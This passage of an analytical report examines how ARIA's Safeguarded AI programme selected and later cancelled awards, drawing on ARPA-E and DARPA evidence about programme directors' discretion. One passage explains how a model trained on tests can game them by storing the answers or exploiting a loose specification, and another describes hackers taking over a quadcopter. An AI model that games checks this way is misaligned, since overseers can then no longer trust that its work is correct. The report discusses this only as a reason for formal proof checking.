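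5. The director proposes a set of projects and defends it at a formal selection meeting, which tests whether the review was fair and whether the choices serve the programme. The director can change the selection after this discussion.
6. The chief executive approves the final selection.

The early steps could differ between calls. In the general procedure, ARIA (2024) had applicants first send a concept paper of up to three pages. The director and at least one outside reviewer would read it, and ARIA would then encourage or discourage a full proposal. For the theory call, ARIA skipped the concept papers and asked for full proposals.

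The quality check was an addition to the general procedure. It saved reviewers from reading hopeless proposals, but it also let two people inside ARIA reject an unusual idea before any outsider saw it. Requiring both to agree gave some protection, though a technical colleague who worked on the programme may have shared the director's blind spots.

Outside reviewers score each criterion and give the whole proposal a separate score, which is not a sum or average of the others. They do not rank the applicants. No reviewer can advance or reject a proposal, and applicants cannot pass or fail the technical review. The director treats the scores as evidence and can recommend a proposal that every outside reviewer disliked, but has to justify the final choice to colleagues.

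ARIA wants proposals to "spike", meaning to be very strong on some criteria even if they are weak on others. Suppose one proposal scores 7 out of 10 on all five criteria, and another scores 10, 10, 5, 4 and 3. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6.4. But the director may be right to choose the second if its team is the only one that can solve a problem on which the rest of the programme depends. A director who simply liked the second proposal's mathematics could make the same choice, and would have to convince only people inside the process that it was justified.

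ARIA required at least two technical reviewers besides the director for the £18 million award, compared with at least three for the planning grants. It partly made up for this by having reviewers meet the shortlisted applicants and allowing outside reviewers to attend the selection meeting. It could also have added more reviewers. Even so, it is hard to see why the programme's biggest decision had the lower minimum.

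The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. Directors must withdraw from any decision about a person or organisation with which they have a real or perceived conflict. They cannot see the proposal, and another programme director leads its evaluation. Such cases are hard to avoid in a small field. Alessandro Abate, who leads one of the theory projects at Oxford, was one of Dalrymple's co-authors on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. If ARIA treated this as a conflict, another director would have led the review of Abate's proposal.

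This protects applicants from favouritism towards friends and colleagues, but not from a director's preference for certain ideas. Nobody has to withdraw because they find an applicant's approach to mathematics convincing. At ARIA that preference is part of the director's job, so the results depend heavily on how broad the director's tastes are.

### What the theory awards had in common

ARIA made 22 theory awards, six more than the most it had expected. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* lists three awards to Oxford projects, of £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000, which total just over £1 million. If ARIA kept to its £3.5 million limit, the other 19 projects received about £130,000 each on average.

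The largest of the three Oxford awards went to Sam Staton's team for work on categorical probability, which applies category theory to probability. Judging by ARIA's descriptions, category theory is central to ten of the 22 projects, and two others use it for part of their work. Someone using different criteria might count one or two more or fewer.

Category theory likely appealed to Dalrymple because he wanted people to be able to connect models from different fields, such as those of an epidemic and a power grid. Engineers can write code to connect two models, but each new pair needs new code. Category theorists look for general rules, including which properties still hold once the models are connected. If a proof about the grid still holds after someone attaches the epidemic model, nobody has to redo it.

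Several projects also built directly on one another. David Jaz Myers and colleagues at Topos Research UK worked on "double categorical systems theory", a framework for describing systems and ways to connect them. Matteo Capucci, an independent researcher, used the same theory to develop a logic for stating what systems should do. Capucci was also on a team working on a logic for verified machine learning, and Owen Lynch belonged to both the Topos team and Staton's.

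The other ten projects had different starting points:

- Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham worked on supermartingale certificates, one of the kinds of proof already in Dalrymple's thesis.
- Radu Calinescu at York planned a general framework for checking models that involve chance, using both expert knowledge and data.
- Fernando Rosas at Sussex studied how much detail a world model needs before it becomes accurate enough to be useful.
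- Vanessa Kosoy's team at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience worked on learning theory for AI that might reach or exceed human intelligence. It included infra-Bayesianism, the little-understood theory of uncertainty that Dalrymple had wanted to use in 2022.

The 22 projects drew on a wider range of institutions than of mathematical ideas. Six had leaders outside universities, including two independent researchers, and three had leaders at universities in Italy or Estonia. A conventional competition might have had more trouble funding some of these people.

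By November 2025, ARIA listed 15 of the projects as active and seven as closed. A closed project may simply have finished, since the first phase was due to end that September. Eight of the ten projects centred on category theory were still active, as were seven of the ten that did not use it. This difference is too small to be evidence that the programme was pushing out people who used other methods.

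### Coherence or too narrow a field

ARIA had good reason to concentrate the theory awards, because it ultimately wanted one language and 22 unrelated kinds of mathematics would not have produced one. ARIA's *Funded projects* says the agency brought in experts from other areas to make sure the approaches would be compatible and practical to compute. ARIA had also told applicants that its list of preferred themes was meant to encourage people in those areas, not to put others off.

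Still, at least six of the 11 themes on the list came from category theory, and researchers read such lists carefully before they spend weeks on a proposal. ARIA soon extended this preference to the software. Its platform call, issued within months of the first theory awards, included software for running category-theory operations quickly on graphics processors among the likely requirements, while the theorists were still supposed to be finding out which mathematics the language needed.

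The concentration seems reasonable for a £3.5 million experiment, but it was riskier as the foundation for a £14.2 million software project. ARIA could have reduced the risk cheaply by paying one team to model the first test problems with the best existing tools. If that team had done nearly as well as the theorists, ARIA would have learned that it could do without much of the new mathematics. In the theory call, ARIA required applicants to explain where earlier work fell short, but did not ask anyone to run this comparison.

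ARIA excluded some rival approaches outright. Theory applicants had little chance if their approach conflicted with probabilistic or causal modelling. In the platform call, ARIA refused to fund "notions of AI safety that do not include formal quantitative guarantees". This ruled out work mainly on better testing, on interpreting what happens inside neural networks, or on using one AI model to watch another. The exclusion is hard to object to in itself, since ARIA was testing a particular thesis and other funders could pay for those methods. But it meant the programme would not directly compare them with Dalrymple's approach.

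For the sociotechnical call, ARIA wanted researchers in law, economics and the social sciences to work on questions such as how a community can agree on acceptable risks. One possible tool was a risk curve, which engineers in industries such as nuclear power use to show how often accidents of different severity may happen. The call was also open to philosophical or strategic work that raised new questions about whether and how to use these systems. ARIA left studies of their effects on society to a later call, expected around late 2026, by which time the most important technical choices would already have been made.

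The applications call excluded verified software. ARIA acknowledged in the call that software was "highly suitable" for a simplified gatekeeper, because developers would not need a separate model of the physical world. It left software out because AI researchers already thought such work was possible and valuable, while ARIA's mission was to change people's view of what was possible. It invited software specialists to suggest physical problems instead, and said it planned a separate call open to them.

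This applied ARIA's mission consistently, but it was a poor way to find the best first test of the thesis. Researchers may agree that something is possible while nobody does it on a useful scale. Software would also have let the teams test AI-written proofs without first solving the hardest modelling problems. ARIA later changed its approach and made verified software the focus of its 2026 cybersecurity awards.

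## When a director should overrule reviewers: evidence from ARPA-E and DARPA

ARIA's directors can recommend a proposal that every outside reviewer disliked. Few public funders give one person this freedom, so there is little evidence about how well it works. The best evidence comes from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of ARPA, which has funded energy research since 2009. Outside experts score every full proposal to the agency, but a programme director decides which ones to recommend. Researchers can therefore compare the proposals that directors chose with the ones that scored highest.

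Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of 5, and there is money for only one. Proposal A gets 4, 4 and 4, and Proposal B gets 5, 5 and 1. A's average is 4 and B's is 3.67, so a funder that ranks proposals by average score will choose A. A director might prefer B, because two reviewers think it is excellent and nobody thinks that about A.

### How ARPA-E's directors used the scores

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses ARPA-E's internal records to measure how often directors made choices like this. It covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, leaving out competitions in which several directors chose together. An average of three reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Directors selected 31% of the proposals. The head of the agency makes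 the formal decision, but staff said the head nearly always follows the director's recommendation.

Goldstein and Kearney then worked out which proposals would have won if ARPA-E had funded the same number in each programme strictly by score. In a programme on batteries for electric cars, for example, the director chose 9 of 74 proposals, so they set the cut-off at the ninth-highest score. They called a project "promoted" if the director funded it despite a score below the cut-off. They used three ranking methods, which produce different results for A and B. The last column of the table covers the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015.

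| Rank proposals by | A (4, 4, 4) | B (5, 5, 1) | Winner | Funded projects that were below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 4 | 1 | A | 52% |
| Average score | 4 | 3.67 | A | 55% |
| Highest score | 4 | 5 | B | 47% |

About half the projects would have been rejected under any one of these rules, and 28% under all three. If the directors had ignored the reviewers, about 69% of their choices would have been below the cut-off. They gave the reviewers' views some weight, but much less than a funder that ranks proposals would. One extra point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under strict ranking.

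The directors tended to choose proposals like B. Among proposals with the same average score, they were more likely to fund the ones that reviewers disagreed about. The advantage seemed to come from having at least one very high score, which Goldstein and Kearney called having a "champion". Once they controlled for the highest score, the lowest made no detectable difference.

They also searched the reviewers' comments for 15 words, such as "risky", "novel" and "unproven". Only "creative" predicted a director's choice better than the average score did alone. If one of three reviewers used it, the chance of selection rose by about 13 percentage points. But only 2% of reviews contained the word, and with 15 words tested, one strong result could be luck.

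### Whether the directors' choices turned out well

Three-quarters of the 165 projects had produced at least one publication, patent application or sign of commercial interest, such as private investment. The promoted projects did about as well as the others. For example, after Goldstein and Kearney allowed for the size of the award, the programme and the type of organisation, projects with low average scores were about 3 percentage points more likely to lead to a patent application. But the margin of error on that estimate is about 23 points in either direction, so the promoted projects could have been considerably better or worse without the researchers being able to tell.

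They made 15 comparisons of this kind, and in two of them the promoted projects did worse. Projects whose lowest score was below the cut-off were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 percentage points less likely to have any output at all. B is in this group because its lowest score was 1. Two results out of 15 could easily be chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a hostile reviewer is always wrong.

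The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody tracked the proposals that directors turned down. If a director funds one proposal over a higher-scoring one and it leads to two good papers, we still don't know what the rejected proposal would have produced. Goldstein and Kearney could compare the lower-scoring projects that directors promoted only with high-scoring projects that directors had also chosen. Their result suggests that once a director has picked a project, the reviewers' score does little to predict its short-term output. It doesn't show that the director picked well, because a director who chose at random would get the same result if the scores were worthless.

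Other research suggests that reviewers' scores have some value, but not much. Goldstein and Kearney describe two analyses of the same data, which covered nearly 30 years of medical research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The first found that better-scoring proposals produced more publications and citations. The second, by different researchers, found that scores predicted results only near the top of the range. A separate group found that reviewers systematically marked down novel proposals, which is the usual reason for letting a director overrule them.

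Publications and patents are also poor measures of progress towards ARPA-E's goal of transforming the American energy system over several decades. A study that ends after six years will probably miss a success on that scale.

Funders could fill the gap by tracking rejected applicants who find funding elsewhere, or by funding a few borderline proposals at random. Buck (2022), in *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, urged new agencies to vary their methods deliberately, so that in five or ten years they would know whether anything had worked. ARIA already has the reviewers' scores and the directors' decisions, so it could let researchers repeat the ARPA-E study.

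Later work on ARPA-E is mostly favourable but does not isolate the effect of directors' discretion. Goldstein and three colleagues found in 2020 that start-ups with ARPA-E funding were more innovative than other clean-energy start-ups. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, an agency spokesperson complained that the study had left out companies that grew from ARPA-E's university projects. In 2026 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended in their second review of the agency that Congress keep funding it reliably. The reviewers found that companies with ARPA-E backing had raised a further $15.2 billion from private investors, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. That is a lot for an agency with a budget of $200 million to $450 million a year, but some of those companies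 might have raised the money anyway.

Much of this evidence also comes from a small group of people. Goldstein and Kearney began their research as consultants to the National Academies' first review of ARPA-E, and Kearney is an investor at a firm that backs some of the agency's companies. ARPA-E paid for the second review, and two members of its committee had declared conflicts of interest. A study by complete outsiders would be valuable, though these ties don't make the findings wrong.

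### Good judgment or favouritism

Whether B is the better choice depends mostly on why one reviewer gave it a 1. Suppose B is a zinc battery, and that reviewer works on lithium and doubts that zinc is worth pursuing. The director can reasonably discount the score. But if the reviewer has noticed that gas would build up in the battery until it burst, that one opinion is worth more than the two 5s. B's average is 3.67 in both cases, so a funder that looks only at averages can't distinguish them. Several ARPA-E directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments instead. Applicants can also reply to the comments, so a director can see whether they have an answer.

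The choice also depends on what the funder wants. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of a result worth £2 million, and project B has a 20% chance of one worth £20 million. B is worth £4 million on average and A only £1.6 million. A director who funds ten projects like B has an 89% chance of at least one success if their results are independent.

Now suppose that all ten projects rely on the same assumption, which has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 40% chance of success, and if it is false they all fail. Each project still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 50%.

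ARPA-E's directors often try to avoid this problem by backing different routes to the same target. In the battery programme, they funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing methods and designs that didn't use lithium. A director might choose a low-scoring proposal because it is unlike everything else in the programme, which a reviewer who has seen only a few proposals would not know. Dalrymple was less able to do this because he needed projects that fit together. The ARPA-E evidence is therefore more encouraging about overruling reviewers to widen a programme than about overruling them to keep one coherent.

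Choosing B is favouritism if the director would not have excused the same score of 1 on a stranger's proposal. Nobody can tell this from the scores, and the director's explanation may not settle it either. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) recounts how ARPA chose a team to build ARPANET. The programme manager, Robert Taylor, preferred a group that included the small firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman over the large contractor Raytheon because he thought it was a better "cultural fit". The network succeeded, but a manager who wanted to help friends could have given the same reason.

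ARPA-E, like ARIA, hands a proposal to another director if the first has a conflict of interest. Goldstein and Kearney did not test whether directors favoured people they knew, and they removed all identifying information from the data before taking it away. They found that promoted projects did about as well as the rest, but this is only weak evidence against favouritism, since a director's friends may be competent.

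A director's taste in ideas can also affect the choice. Suppose B is a category theory project. The two 5s come from category theorists, and the 1 comes from a grid engineer who can't see how anyone would use the result. A director who loves category theory will probably find the 5s more convincing, although the engineer may be the only reviewer who knows whether the work is needed. Before overruling the engineer, the director could write down why the objection is wrong and what result would show that the engineer was right. Somebody else could check two years later whether that had happened.

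ARPA-E's staff test ideas partly by arguing with each other. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), directors pitch their programmes to colleagues and expect them to criticise the technical details. Several former directors said the worst thing that could happen to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. This is a good habit, but it works only if some colleagues think differently from the director. ARPA-E recruited mainly by word of mouth, which tends to bring in people the existing staff admire.

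Funders can also give unusual ideas a champion without giving a director so much power. IFP, an American think tank, suggests trying "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the others dislike. B would then win because one of its two admirers was willing to use a ticket on it. Spreading this power among reviewers makes the results depend less on one person's taste, but leaves no one responsible for making the projects serve a common goal. On 2 December, Patel (2026) reported in *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* that ARPA-E was also testing a quicker way to fund exploratory research outside its established programmes.

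### Changing projects after the award

A director who takes risks on proposals can correct some mistakes later. In *Know when to fold ‘em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney studied how ARPA-E's directors lengthened, shortened, expanded, cut and stopped projects. They made changes often, most of all to timelines, and reacted more strongly to bad performance than to good. The directors reviewed progress every quarter, and projects that missed a major milestone were far more likely to end early.

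Even so, Azoulay and colleagues report that projects were more likely to gain time and money than to lose them. Among the 165 completed projects, the average length grew from 2.2 years to 2.7, and the average award grew by 11%, to $2.38 million.

Goldstein and Kearney found that projects the directors had cut back produced fewer early results than projects that ended up at a similar size without cuts. They concluded that active management reduces risk across a set of projects. The most natural explanation is that directors can recognise weak projects and limit the losses. But a sudden budget cut may also cause a team to produce less. As with Proposal A, nobody can observe what a stopped project would have achieved.

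Azoulay and colleagues suspect that giving directors discretion over awards works less well if they cannot change projects afterwards. A funder that copies only ARPA-E's discretion over awards may therefore do badly. ARIA gives its directors both powers.

The ARPA-E research is about choosing and managing projects within a programme. Dalrymple's most important decision was choosing the programme's thesis, and no comparable set of scores exists for rival theses. The nearest evidence on that choice is the history of earlier programmes, which is much less systematic.

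### HACMS

Kathleen Fisher created the DARPA programme HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) to protect vehicles from hackers. Like Safeguarded AI, it relied on formal methods. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes three phases of 18 months each. At the end of each phase, the researchers had to give working vehicles to a "Red Team" of professional hackers.

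The Red Team first attacked the original vehicles for six weeks and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and then sending their own commands.

In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it would discard malformed messages and any from unauthorised senders, and that an attacker could not exploit common errors in how programs use memory. The Red Team had all the source code and another six weeks, but could not break in by radio. The new software lacked a few of the old functions, including about a fifth of the satellite navigation.

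For a second, harder test, the researchers used seL4, a small operating-system core that other researchers had already proved correct, to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments. They put the essential software in one and an unverified camera program in the other. This time the Red Team started with full control of the camera's compartment. They destroyed the camera program during a flight but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flying. Boeing's engineers set up the software in a similar way on an unmanned helicopter that could also carry two pilots. It flew 18 months ahead of schedule, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

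In the third phase, the researchers added proven software that kept the helicopter inside a set area. Neither malware from a disloyal mechanic nor an infected camera could make it leave.

These results are impressive, but they were reported by people who worked on the programme. The Red Team also had only six weeks, and could not touch the vehicles or attack the hardware, which the researchers assumed to be correct. Fisher and colleagues give CompCert as an example of a proof with faulty assumptions. CompCert translates code into a form computers can run, and comes with a proof that it does so correctly. Other researchers tested it and found bugs, all in an unverified part or in its description of the hardware.

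HACMS shows that proofs can make real machines much harder to attack, but Safeguarded AI started from a weaker position. DARPA's confidence in HACMS rested on two existing systems, seL4 and CompCert. Others had already spent 11 person-years proving seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code correct. Outsiders could also test Fisher's goal by checking whether a hacker could take control of the helicopter, whereas Dalrymple's teams first had to invent a language for describing the world outside the computer. HACMS is therefore better evidence for the software projects that Ammann chose in 2026 than for the original thesis.

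### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative looks more like the original thesis. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent about $1 billion on an integrated plan for machine intelligence. Researchers would develop better chips, new kinds of computers and AI software, then combine them in demonstrations such as a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. They made useful advances, particularly in computers that do many calculations at once, but did not achieve machine intelligence.

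In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman concluded that the goal of machine intelligence gave the separate projects a common purpose but did not solve the problem of coordinating them. Azoulay and colleagues knew of no other academics whom DARPA had allowed to use its internal archives.

The parts of DARPA's plan depended on each other, much like Dalrymple's three areas. The self-driving vehicle needed both faster computers and AI that could recognise a road, so a delay in either could hold up the vehicle. In HACMS, by contrast, the quadcopter team had something worth testing after 16 months, whether or not the later phases succeeded.

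But Strategic Computing had several leaders. DARPA changed directors more than once in those ten years, and different managers ran the parts of the plan. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what happens when one person holds on to a mistaken idea. It could even be used to argue for a single director, who might have coordinated the parts better, though no manager could have made the AI of the 1980s good enough for the demonstrations. HACMS probably also outlasted its founder's time at DARPA, since Fisher was at Tufts University when she and two DARPA colleagues described the final phase.

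The two programmes suggest that a programme's starting point matters more than its number of directors. Fisher extended two proven pieces of software, while the planners of Strategic Computing needed several breakthroughs at about the same time. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and DARPA's methods have changed too much for its overall record to settle the question. In the 1960s and 1990s its managers mostly backed talented people and gave them freedom, while under some later directors they stopped projects that missed fixed milestones.

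### Does AI safety suit the ARPA model?

The ARPA model gives directors much of the freedom that researchers have elsewhere, which is not always an improvement. Azoulay and two colleagues found in 2011 that biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who were free to change direction, produced more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose grants tied them to a fixed plan. Azoulay, Fuchs and other colleagues therefore proposed three conditions for a field to be "ARPA-ble", or suited to the model.

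The ARPA model suits a clear mission with measurable steps. ARPA-E's battery programme aimed for $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the usual cost was $800 to $1,200, so anyone could check whether a team was getting closer. Azoulay and colleagues thought an American project to "revolutionise" the understanding of the human brain was a poor fit, because nobody can measure that understanding.

AI safety as a whole has the same problem, since researchers do not agree on how to measure it. Dalrymple's programme has less of this problem, because a proof certificate either passes or fails and a team can compare the certified controller with the existing one. But a team can make a certificate easier to get by choosing a convenient world model. For the measure to be fair, someone outside the team would have to approve the world model first, or test the controller on a real system as the Red Team did.

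Azoulay and colleagues describe progress in a technology as an S-shaped curve. At first, a lot of effort brings little improvement. Then progress speeds up, and it slows again as the technology matures. They think the ARPA model works best near the start of the curve, when the technology exists but few people have explored it, and is a poor choice for basic research with no practical goal or for small improvements to something that already works.

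Formal verification with AI was a good match in 2024. People had verified small systems by hand, and AI was just starting to make the work cheaper. World models for safety proofs were less developed. Parts of Dalrymple's theory call were close to basic mathematics, though they had a practical purpose. Large companies' spending drove most of the improvement in AI, so ARIA could expect its money to make more difference to tools and specifications than to AI's general ability to write proofs.

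The ARPA model suits fields where barriers stop private firms from doing the work. New energy technologies need a lot of capital and have to compete with established suppliers straight away, so investors often stay out. Drug development suits the model less well because large companies regularly buy promising drugs from small ones and finish the trials.

AI in general clearly fails this condition because private money is plentiful, but AI safety comes much closer to meeting it. A company that spends heavily on reducing the risk of a catastrophe pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, so it will tend to spend too little. A public funder is less useful for safety work that helps AI make fewer mistakes, because customers will pay for that.

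These barriers are a reason for public funding, but they also make the results harder to use. The economist David Mowery told Congress in 2006 that DARPA's success depended on having the military as its single customer. Azoulay and colleagues disagreed, pointing out that the military now buys only a small share of the computers and chips that DARPA helps to develop. They thought DARPA's clear mission mattered more.

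For safety proofs, Mowery's argument is stronger than they allow. Fisher and colleagues hoped that the military would require proofs in its contracts, so that companies would learn the methods and later use them for pacemakers and insulin pumps. They also thought that companies would invest more in verification if the law made them liable for damage from faulty software. ARIA cannot buy certified AI on that scale or change liability law. A director who was right to overrule the reviewers would still need a regulator, an insurer or a large customer to want the result.

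## Changing course: the cancelled machine-learning award

The largest award in Dalrymple's plan was £18 million for one non-profit organisation to do all the programme's machine-learning research. ARIA cancelled the competition before anyone won it. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for would soon exist without ARIA's help.

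### The decision

In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple described a conversation with Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer. Dalrymple mentioned that he would probably select no team. Applications were about to close, and it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the competition at that stage until Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who told them to go ahead.

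All four people worked for ARIA. Dalrymple did not mention asking outside reviewers, applicants or Yoshua Bengio, although ARIA (2024) had appointed Bengio to advise on machine learning and applications in particular. Dalrymple may have asked them separately. Neither Bengio nor any applicant seems to have given a public account of the decision, so this account relies on one participant's interview with his employer. In its list of old calls, ARIA says only that it cancelled the area "as part of a strategic pivot".

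The four of them probably made the decision in September, about two months before the interview appeared. ARIA had set an application deadline of 1 October and planned to tell applicants the result on 17 November. Unless ARIA extended the deadline, a conversation held just before applications closed must have happened before October.

In April 2025, ARIA had warned applicants that it might fund "zero teams" if none of them inspired enough confidence. A team could reduce that risk by writing a better proposal, but no proposal could have protected it from Dalrymple's new view that the work itself was worth much less.

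### What the applicants lost

ARIA had paid some of the applicants to write their proposals. If five teams shared the planning money equally, each received £200,000. They should have nearly finished writing by late September.

Other teams had no grant. ARIA accepted short outline proposals from latecomers until 17 August and offered the successful ones a meeting with the programme team, including Bengio, but no money. Two people working full-time on a proposal from the day the main call opened would have done about six months' unpaid work between them. Applicants had also needed promises of money from outside funders, which were conditional on ARIA's award, and ARIA encouraged them to get letters from people who would join if they won.

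Even so, stopping was probably kinder to the applicants than carrying on. If ARIA was more likely than not to choose nobody, each of five equally good applicants had less than a one-in-ten chance of winning.

ARIA may also have given up useful evidence. Applicants had to measure what off-the-shelf AI could already do and forecast its progress, so several teams had spent months on the question that Dalrymple was now answering from the trend in frontier models. ARIA could have cancelled the award and still asked applicants for the few pages containing their measurements and forecasts. Applicants had an incentive to conclude that specialised work was necessary, but ARIA could have checked their measurements. Dalrymple did not say whether ARIA collected this material.

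### Where the money went

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tooling area, a large increase on the £24 million for the area's earlier calls and their planned second phases. Dalrymple had originally wanted tools for certifying AI that controls physical systems such as power grids. He now wanted them to cover software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge as well. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated wires.

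He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the tools. A model trained to pass tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem. If the tests for a sorting program use ten lists, for example, the model can write a program that stores the ten answers. A proof checker accepts the program only if the program meets its specification for every list, so storing answers doesn't help. The model can still exploit a careless specification. If the specification requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

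This changed who would control the machine-learning work. A few months earlier, ARIA had wanted a secure laboratory with a board whose only mission was to serve humanity. Dalrymple now expected AI companies to develop similar abilities under their own rules. If they were going to do that anyway, a careful British non-profit could not have stopped the methods from spreading. But it could have shown other developers how to govern an AI laboratory well, and faster progress in AI had not made that less useful.

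The cancellation also left a gap in the plan for maintaining the platform's code, which the machine-learning organisation was supposed to take over in 2027. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann still listed how to maintain and govern the open-source tools after the programme as an open question.

ARIA then changed its plans for the applications area, announcing in early 2026 that it would not hold the second applications call, for which it had budgeted just over £8 million, and would concentrate on cybersecurity instead. It had planned to narrow the applications to two to four areas in July 2026 and have teams deliver products or pilots in those areas by the end of 2027. The existing projects continued to their planned end dates, and ARIA considered extending a few of them. In one of these projects, a team led by the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply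 chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

Dropping the second applications phase removed the programme's most direct test of the main objection to its 2024 thesis. Critics doubted that anyone could write models of the physical and social world that were both sound and useful, and faster AI progress did not settle the question. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and supply chains as the tools improve, but the programme ends in 2027.

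It is also unclear how much of the £18 million stayed in tooling. The first phases of the original calls, including the planning grants, had a combined budget of £27.5 million. With the £18 million for tooling and the £22 million that ARIA has since awarded to cybersecurity projects, that comes to £67.5 million, but ARIA still gives the programme's total as £59 million. ARIA may have spent less than planned on the early calls, moved part of the £18 million again or found money elsewhere.

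### The hypothesis that ARIA said had failed

ARIA said it cancelled the machine-learning award because general-purpose AI was improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. It said it changed the applications area because this progress was "falsifying" one of the programme's original assumptions, that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI has both good and harmful uses.

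The hypothesis probably mattered because of how ARIA expected gatekeepers to attract users. If developers thought their best models were too dangerous to release as public chatbots, they would need another way to make money from them. They could restrict access to a model and sell only products that came with a proof, such as a controller for a power grid. But if developers sell general access to the same model, a grid operator can use the model directly, and the gatekeeper has to compete with that option.

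"Falsifying" is too strong for what happened. Faster progress makes models more capable, but public access to them depends on what companies release and what governments allow. ARIA did not name the models it had in mind or say what evidence would have supported the hypothesis. A claim that something "might not" happen is also very hard to falsify.

Dalrymple seems to think that controlling access to the most capable models is still worth trying. He discussed the programme in a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, titled *Alignment with Awakening*. According to the show notes, he still considers international agreements against misuse possible and important. Under these agreements, companies would keep their most capable models behind filters and not release the weights.

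According to the notes, he had also given up on the broader assumption that countries would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely. He blamed China's effort to overcome its shortage of advanced chips. But he remained optimistic about the economics, estimating that provably safe solutions could eventually account for 5–12% of GDP. In 2024 his argument about the AI race had required guaranteed systems to provide more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. The two percentages measure different things, but he evidently lost much more confidence in the politics of his plan than in the engineering.

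### Checking the forecast

Dalrymple supported his decision with data from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. The paper defines a model's time horizon as how long people need for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. The best model's time horizon was about an hour, and the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months for six years.

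By the spring of 2026, AI could sometimes do much longer jobs. Ammann cites *MirrorCode* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new version of a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. Human engineers would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks to do the same job. At the old pace, a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to only about four hours by May 2026. One success does not establish a time horizon, but even two weeks is far longer than four hours, so the result fits Dalrymple's view that AI was progressing faster than expected.

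The pace of progress matters a great deal for a two-year award starting in January 2026. Suppose the programme needed AI that could do a job that takes an expert a 40-hour week. If time horizons double every seven months, general-purpose AI would reach that level in about April 2028, after the programme has ended. If they double every four months, it would do so around the end of 2026, halfway through the award.

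A task is within a model's time horizon even if the model succeeds only half the time. That success rate is often good enough for proofs, because the checker rejects the failures and the model can try again. If attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 97% of the time. The same rate isn't good enough for world models, because no checker can reject one that misdescribes a supply chain.

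AI was also getting better at formal proof, and Ammann lists two examples in her thesis. In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which learned to prove a theorem by splitting it into smaller goals. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published by Hubert and colleagues in November 2025, describes a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs for problems as hard as those in the top school mathematics competition.

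These systems are good evidence that AI can write difficult proofs in mathematics. But proof was only part of what the cancelled organisation would have worked on. ARIA had given it four objectives:

| Objective | What the organisation would have developed | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| World modelling | AI that turns human knowledge into formal models people can audit | Very little, because a mathematics problem is already far more precise than most knowledge about grids or supply chains |
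| Coherent reasoning | Efficient ways to draw correct conclusions from an uncertain model | AI can reason exactly about hard mathematics problems; estimating probabilities is a different task |
| Safety verification | AI that proves a plan is safe or limits the probability of harm | Strong support for the proofs, less for the probabilities |
| Policy training | Controllers that perform well with safety guarantees, plus a safe backup | Almost nothing, because neither the proofs nor METR's software tasks involve training a controller |

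Researchers had trained both systems specifically to write proofs, so the proofs do not show that specialised training was unnecessary either. Companies can also include such training in their general-purpose models. The evidence supports the narrower claim that ARIA did not need to pay for AI that could write proofs. This claim mattered most for the £18 million, because a small public award is poor value if richer companies are already doing the same work.

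Progress also seems to have changed how people do the remaining work. In the July 2026 interview, Dalrymple said that people in the programme now often put an AI model in a container with ordinary coding tools. The model writes software, and people take it out and use it only after the model has proved that it meets certain criteria. This is much simpler than the original plan to adapt copies of a frontier model for several specialised jobs.

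### A quick correction or a late one

On a favourable reading, the model worked as ARIA intends and let a director quickly cut work that no longer seemed worth the money. Dalrymple needed one conversation and one call to stop the biggest award in his programme. A director who had to persuade a large committee might have found it easier to fund the best applicant than to cancel the award.

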